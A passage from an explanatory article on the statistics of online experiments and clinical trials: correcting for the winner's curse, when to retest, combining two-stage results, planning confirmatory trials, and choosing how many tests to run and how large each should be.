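The sacrifice can be smaller in practice. Bastani and colleagues used data from a trial that sent 22 different text messages, or none, to 680,000 pharmacy patients to encourage flu vaccination. A model that picked the most promising message for each patient predicted a 20% increase in the vaccination rate. On separate test data, the estimated increase was 3.5% and not significant. The new method found a policy with a similar estimated increase, but this one was significant at the 5% level. Another policy was significant at the 1% level but had only half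 the estimated benefit.

The new method's predictions were still far too optimistic, so its users need the separate evaluation too. They should commit to one policy before that evaluation, because using the test data to choose among several would reintroduce the winner's curse.

### Is the guarantee worth its price?

The main objection to these rules is that they give up expected value. In the example programme with a launch cost of 0.3, the net gain from 100 tests falls from 2.3 points to 1.5 if the one-sided 95% lower bound must exceed the cost. If launches are free, it falls from 9.7 to 5.1.

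If a page isn't worth its cost, the guarantee limits the chance of launching it to 5%. The share of launched pages that aren't worth their cost can be higher. In the example programme it is about one in six, compared with one in three under the posterior-mean rule. Correcting for selection can increase the gains lost through caution. Berman and colleagues warn that some corrections add so much uncertainty that managers may reject a beneficial treatment.

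Andrews and Chen's reply concerns managers who trust the certificate but can't check the analyst's prior or model. Andrews and Chen scale losses from 0 to 1 and assume the manager has a safe option with a known loss. If the manager adopts a recommendation only when its 95% certificate is at least as good as the safe option, the expected loss can exceed the safe loss by at most 5% of the gap between the safe loss and the worst possible loss. With a safe loss of 0.4, the expected loss is at most 0.43, even if the analyst is incompetent or has different goals.

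They also describe a compromise for a manager who has beliefs about the treatment but worries that those beliefs are wrong. The manager always adopts a recommendation whose certificate is at least as good as the safe option. If the certificate is somewhat worse but the manager still expects the treatment to be better, they adopt the treatment with a probability that falls as the certificate gets worse. A manager who worries enough about the worst case should never adopt anything.

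This reply is convincing for a ministry that makes one large decision on an outside consultant's advice, but weaker for a shop that tests 100 pages a year and knows its own prior. The shop's small losses and gains largely average out over the year, so a separate guarantee for each page adds very little protection.

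## When is it better to test again before deciding?

A shop that has tested a page once can launch it, reject it or test it again. A second test is worth running if it could change the decision and the expected improvement exceeds the cost of the test and the delay. The shop can calculate that improvement from the first test's posterior before collecting new data.

### The value of a second test

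Suppose the checkout page that tested at +1.2 points costs the equivalent of 0.5 points to launch. Its true effect has a posterior mean of 0.55 points and a standard deviation of 0.35 points. After the launch cost, launching is worth 0.05 points more on average than rejecting the page, so the shop should launch if it has to decide today. But there is a 44% chance that the true effect is smaller than the cost.

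The shop could repeat the test with another 7,200 visitors in each group. The prior and the two results would have equal weight, so the new posterior mean would be (−0.1 + 1.2 + x₂)/3, where x₂ is the second raw estimate. This exceeds 0.5 only if x₂ is above +0.4. Given what the shop already knows, there is a 40% chance that x₂ will be lower than that. In those cases the shop would drop a page it would otherwise have launched, and avoid an average loss of about 0.15 points. The second test therefore adds 0.40 × 0.15, or about 0.06 points, before subtracting the cost of running it.

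For the general formula, let d be the distance between the current posterior mean and the cost, r the current posterior standard deviation and s₂ the standard error of the second test. Seen from today, the updated posterior mean is normally distributed around the current one, with standard deviation

u = r²/√(r² + s₂²),

and the second test adds

u · φ(d/u) − d · Φ(−d/u).

This is equivalent to Azevedo and colleagues' formula for the value of an experiment, with the first test's posterior as the prior. For the checkout page, u is 0.20. If the shop could learn the true effect exactly, u would equal r, and the knowledge would add 0.12 points. A second test of the same size therefore adds half as much, and one four times as large adds about 0.09 points.

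The next table shows how this value depends on the first result, with the cost still at 0.5 points.

| First raw estimate | Posterior mean | Value of deciding now | Added by a second equal test | Added by perfect knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.006 | 0.04 |
| +0.8 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.027 | 0.08 |
| +1.0 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.059 | 0.12 |
| +1.1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.081 | 0.14 |
| +1.2 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.059 | 0.12 |
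| +1.4 | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.027 | 0.08 |
| +1.7 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.006 | 0.04 |

A second test is most valuable when the posterior mean equals the cost, and its value falls quickly as the mean moves away from the cost in either direction. The page that tested at +1.0 is as good a candidate for retesting as the one that tested at +1.2, so a shop that retests only its apparent winners misses half of the useful cases.

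Delay matters more for the winners, because the shop gives up their expected gain while it waits, whereas a page it would otherwise reject has no expected gain to lose. If we ignore any gain from visitors who see the new page during the second test, the page that tested at +1.2 needs a useful life about 1.9 times as long as the test to make the delay worthwhile. The multiple is 6.5 at +1.4 and 48 at +1.7.

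With the cost of 0.3 points used earlier, the checkout page's estimated effect is well above the threshold, and a second test raises the expected gain by only 0.011 points. With a million visitors a month and a profit of $5 per purchase, that is worth about $550 a month. At a cost of 0.5 points, the same test is worth about $2,900 a month.

### Combining the two results

After the second test, the shop has to decide how to use the first result. The second estimate alone is unbiased, because it wasn't used to choose the page. A simple average of the two is too high on average, because it includes half of the first test's upward bias. The posterior mean uses both results and is still right on average.

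The table compares these estimates for pages in the example programme that passed the threshold of +0.98 in their first test.

| Estimate | Average error (points) | Typical error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| First test, raw | +0.69 | 0.79 |
| First test, shrunk | 0 | 0.35 |
| Second test, raw | 0 | 0.50 |
| Simple average of both tests | +0.35 | 0.47 |
| Posterior mean from both tests | 0 | 0.29 |

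Discarding the first test wastes a lot of information. With a reliable prior, the shrunk estimate from the first test alone is more accurate than the raw estimate from a second test. Even the simple average of the two raw estimates, which is biased upward, has a slightly smaller typical error than the second estimate alone, though adding up these averages across many launches would overestimate the total effect.

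The choice of estimate can change the decision. If the checkout page scores +0.3 in its second test, the simple average is +0.75, which exceeds a cost of 0.5, but the posterior mean is +0.47, which is just below it. If the page scores +0.45, we would reject it based on the second test alone but launch it based on the posterior mean of +0.52, which is just above the cost.

### Screening many treatments and validating the best

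Companies often plan from the start to compare several versions in a screening test, then test the best one against the control again. *Statistical Inference in Two-Stage Online Controlled Experiments with Treatment Selection and Validation* (Deng, Li and Guo, 2014) describes this practice at Bing, where the screening test usually has two to ten versions. Analysts traditionally reported only the estimate from the second test, which is unbiased but ignores the screening data.

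Deng and colleagues found that a company can use the same users in both stages, rather than reserve separate traffic for each, if it randomly assigns them again for the second stage. The two estimates are then only negligibly correlated, because individual users respond differently to the treatment. For a treatment that changes a metric by about 1%, they put the correlation at no more than about 0.0001.

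Their significance test uses a weighted average of the winner's screening and validation estimates. They simulate the whole procedure, including the choice of the winner, to see how large this average gets when no treatment works. In one simulation with ten equally good treatments, where screening could not pick a bad one, the combined test had 81% power, compared with about 68% for the validation stage alone. In a separate simulation where no treatment worked, the false-positive rate was 5.1%, close to the intended 5%.

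Deng and colleagues estimate the winner's effect by correcting the screening estimate for selection and then averaging it with the validation estimate. Even if the correction is imperfect, an equal-weight average has a lower mean squared error than the validation estimate alone whenever the corrected screening estimate's mean squared error is less than three times the validation estimate's. Their preferred correction predicts the bias from the gap between the best and second-best candidates. It needs no record of past experiments, so it suits a team that can't use the posterior mean.

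Drug developers face the same problem when they test two doses, drop one and continue the trial with the other. *Adjustment for Inconsistency in Adaptive Phase 2/3 Designs with Dose Optimization* (2025) notes that pooling both stages produces too many false positives if a lucky result influenced the choice of dose. Under one of its rules, the analyst pools the data only when the two stages' estimates are close enough, and otherwise uses the second stage alone. The analyst also uses a stricter significance level to control the overall false positive rate.

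#### How to divide the participants

The best way to divide participants depends on the experimenter's goal. Choosing between two treatments requires enough people on both, while estimating the winner's effect precisely requires more people on the likely winner and the control, and fewer on the likely loser.

Xu, Qian and Gao (2025), in *MUSE*, combine the two aims in one quantity, the expected squared difference between the estimate reported for the winner and the true effect of the best treatment. If the estimate is unbiased for whichever treatment wins, this equals

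(gap between the treatments)² × (probability of choosing the worse one) + (expected variance of the estimate).

A 10% chance of a wrong choice adds 0.1 to this total if the treatments differ by one point, but only 0.001 if they differ by a tenth of a point. So when the treatments are close, the experimenter can concentrate on estimating the winner's effect. The experimenter uses a first stage to estimate the gap and the variances, then divides the remaining participants based on these estimates. Xu and colleagues prove that in large samples this method is as precise as if the experimenter had known the better treatment from the start.

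The formula for removing the winner's bias uses the true gap between the treatments, which the experimenter has to estimate. If the estimated gap is partly due to chance, the correction can be wrong, as with the bootstrap. The corrected estimate is therefore less certain to be unbiased in a small experiment.

### Planning a confirmatory trial

An inflated first estimate leads planners to make the next trial too small, as in the earlier follow-up example. The required sample is inversely proportional to the square of the assumed effect, so if the true effect is half the assumed one, the trial needs four times as many participants as planned. At its planned size, a trial designed for 80% power would have only 29%. If the true effect is just 10% smaller than assumed, power falls to 71%.

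Drug companies usually run a fairly small phase 2 trial to see whether a drug looks promising, then a larger phase 3 trial to confirm the result. *Understanding and adjusting for the selection bias from a proof-of-concept study* (Qu, Du and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of anifrolumab, a lupus drug. In phase 2, 62.6% of patients on the drug responded, compared with 40.2% on placebo. In the first phase 3 trial, the figures were 36.2% and 40.4%, so the drug did slightly worse than placebo. In the second, they were 55.5% and 37.3%, a difference close to the one in phase 2. Qu and colleagues found no clear difference in design or patients that would explain the first phase 3 result.

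One way to correct the phase 2 estimate is to use the posterior mean, with a prior estimated from the company's related compounds, including those that failed in trials. In an application to diabetes and immunology drugs, this method seemed to reduce the overestimation of their effects.

Many planners use simpler discounts. *Optimal designs for phase II/III drug development programs* (Erdmann, Kirchner and colleagues, 2020) discusses two. One keeps a fixed share of the phase 2 estimate, such as 90%, and the other subtracts one or two standard errors from it. The table applies both to the checkout page, with a follow-up test planned for 80% power at the assumed effect. The last column allows for the shop's uncertainty about the true effect.

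| Basis for planning | Assumed effect (points) | Visitors per group | Probability of a significant gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw estimate | 1.20 | 9,800 | 30% |
| 90% of raw estimate | 1.08 | 12,100 | 35% |
| Raw estimate minus one standard error | 0.70 | 28,800 | 56% |
| Posterior mean | 0.55 | 46,700 | 66% |
| Raw estimate minus two standard errors | 0.20 | 353,000 | 87% |

Reducing this estimate by 10% barely helps, because more than half of it is probably luck. Subtracting a standard error works better because it reduces noisy estimates more. Even a trial planned on the posterior mean has only a 66% chance of success, since the true effect may well be smaller than that mean. Statisticians call this probability, averaged over the possible true effects, "assurance".

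Erdmann and colleagues searched for the combinations of discount, phase 3 entry threshold and trial size with the highest expected payoff. Planning with a discounted estimate generally beat planning with the raw one, but no single discount was best for every drug. They also cite De Martini's recommendation that phase 2 be at least two thirds as large as the ideal phase 3 trial, though in practice the average is about a quarter.

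A planner can also ignore the first estimate and start from what similar treatments usually achieve. Before retesting the rounded buttons, Kohavi and colleagues looked at repositories of past tests. They designed their first two repeats to detect a 2% relative gain and the third to detect 0.5%. They also cite Simonsohn's suggestion that a replication should have 2.5 times the original sample. Here that would have meant about 2,300 visits, enough to detect a relative gain of about 42% with 80% power. Such a repeat could have cast doubt on the original 55% gain but could not have shown whether the buttons had an effect of realistic size.

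The shop doesn't need a significant result to launch a page, so it doesn't have to plan for 80% power. At a launch cost of 0.5 points, a follow-up with the usual 7,200 visitors per group provides half the value of perfect knowledge. A drug company has less choice of sample size if a regulator requires a significant result.

### Earning while testing

In a staged rollout, a company gives a new version to some customers before deciding what everyone else will get. Customers in the test also buy things, so a test that is too large gives too many of them the worse version. *Test & Roll* (Feit and Berman, 2018) calculates the test size that maximizes total profit from customers in the test and those who come later.

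Suppose there are N customers and two versions, neither of which looks better beforehand. The company shows each version to n customers and gives the winner to the rest. Let R be the variance of individual customers' outcomes divided by the variance of the versions' true averages. The best test size is

n = √(N·R/4 + (3R/4)²) − 3R/4.

Suppose the true effects of two new checkout pages vary as in the example programme, with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. A single visitor's outcome has a standard deviation of about 30 points, so R is (30/0.5)², or 3,600. With 100,000 visitors in total, the best test has about 7,160 per page, almost exactly the shop's usual size. With a million visitors, it has about 27,400 per page. The best size grows roughly with the square root of the total number of visitors, because a decision that affects more people justifies more testing.

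A conventional test with 80% power to detect a difference of half a percentage point would need about 56,000 visitors per page, more than the shop has in the smaller case. The smaller test leads the shop to choose the worse page about 20% of the time, but mostly when the pages are nearly equal. On average, it produces 197 more purchases than choosing at random, out of a possible 282.

Feit and Berman estimated a prior from 2,101 website tests. For a site with 100,000 visitors, the profit-maximizing test had 2,284 people in each group, while a conventional test designed to detect a 2% gain needed 18,468. The profit-maximizing test captured 91% of the possible improvement over a random choice, and the conventional test captured 63%. For online advertising, where sales vary much more between customers, the conventional test needed more people than the whole population of a million. The profit-maximizing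 test needed 11,391 people per group and chose the wrong treatment 6.9% of the time.

Thompson sampling, an adaptive method, can earn slightly more. It keeps updating the probability that each version is better and assigns new customers accordingly. In the website example, it captured 99% of the possible improvement because it can recover from an unlucky start. Feit and Berman still find the two-stage version attractive because it is easier to run and has a clear decision point.

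When the company knows more about one version, it should assign more test customers to the other, because it has more to learn about that one. For example, a new design should get a larger group than a familiar default. Launch costs would also change the calculation, and the formula assumes that the effect measured in the test lasts.

### Many small tests or a few large ones?

A company with a fixed number of users can also choose how many ideas to test. Running more tests gives it more chances to find a good idea, but each test has fewer users, so its result is noisier. The best number of tests depends on how the value of a test grows with its number of users.

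The example programme's 100 tests combined use 720,000 visitors in each of the two groups. The table shows what happens if the shop divides the same visitors among a different number of equally good ideas and uses the best launch threshold for each test size.

| Number of tests | Visitors per group | Total gain if launches are free (points) | Net gain at a launch cost of 0.3 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
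| 25 | 28,800 | 3.3 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 7,200 | 9.7 | 2.3 |
| 400 | 1,800 | 19.2 | 1.3 |
| 1,100 | 655 | 23.0 | 0.1 |
| 3,200 | 225 | 17.3 | 0.0 |

If launches are free, the shop does best with about 1,100 tiny tests. If each launch costs 0.3, the best number is about 135, close to what it already runs. Under a normal prior, a very small test has almost no value because even a good result is too noisy to overcome the expectation that the page isn't worth launching. As the test gets larger, its value rises at an increasing rate, then levels off once the test is large enough to settle most decisions. A launch cost lowers the initial expectation, so each test has to be larger to be useful.

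Each extra participant may also cost money. Azevedo and colleagues give the example of a firm with 1,000 business units and an idea that it expects to reduce revenue by 5%, with a standard deviation of 5 points. If testing in every unit costs 1% of revenue, the best test uses 110 units and earns the firm an average of 0.16% of revenue. A conventional power calculation to detect a 2.5% gain gives 890 units, and a test of that size loses the firm about 0.5% of revenue on average, mostly because of the cost of the test. If testing in every unit costs 5% of revenue, the firm should not test at all.

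#### The effect of fat tails

Azevedo and colleagues show in *A/B Testing with Fat Tails* that the case for small tests is much stronger if a few ideas are exceptionally good, and the paper's 2018 draft explains why. Suppose the probability of an effect larger than δ falls in proportion to δ^(−α), so a smaller α means fatter tails. A company that runs small tests and launches only ideas whose estimates are at least five standard errors above zero would find nearly all ideas with true effects above, say, seven standard errors.

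The value of those ideas is proportional to the standard error raised to the power −(α − 1). The standard error falls with the square root of the number of users n, so the value grows in proportion to n^((α−1)/2). If α is below 3, the exponent is less than 1 and the first users in a test add the most value, so the company should test every idea, even if each test is small. If α is above 3, the first few users add almost nothing, and a company with few users should concentrate them on some of its ideas.

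In the draft, estimates from about 1,500 Bing tests put α between 0.8 and 1.3 for four short-term metrics, but near 4 for two measures of long-term engagement. The same company might therefore prefer small tests for one goal and large tests for another. Running 20% more tests, each correspondingly smaller, would have increased the total gain on the main short-term metric by an estimated 18%. Bing could have found the extra ideas by no longer screening out proposals before testing, but the 18% estimate assumes the rejected proposals were as good as the others. Software faults can produce extreme results that look like the effects of very good ideas, so the researchers removed suspicious tests before estimating the tails.

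#### Netflix's normal prior

Sudijono and colleagues found that small tests can be best even without fat tails. They fitted a normal prior to one Netflix programme and considered how to divide 250 million users among new ideas. If launches and tests were free, Netflix should have run several orders of magnitude more tests than it did, each with far fewer users than the usual several million.

This is consistent with the theorem about thin tails, which recommends concentrating users when they are scarce. Under a normal prior, one test size gives the most value per user. If the company has enough users to test every idea at that size or larger, it should test them all and divide the users equally. Netflix's tests were far larger than that size, so it was short of ideas rather than users. Adding a fixed cost for each test reduced the best number of tests, but in the cases Sudijono and colleagues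 examined, the best number was still at least several times the current one.

The recommendation depends on the shop finding that many more ideas of the same quality, and on their effects adding up. Following it also makes correcting the estimates more important. If the shop ran 1,100 tests and launches were free, the raw estimates for the launched pages would average 2.1 points, but their true effects would average less than 0.1. The programme's total gain would be at its largest, but the raw estimates would overstate it about 25-fold.
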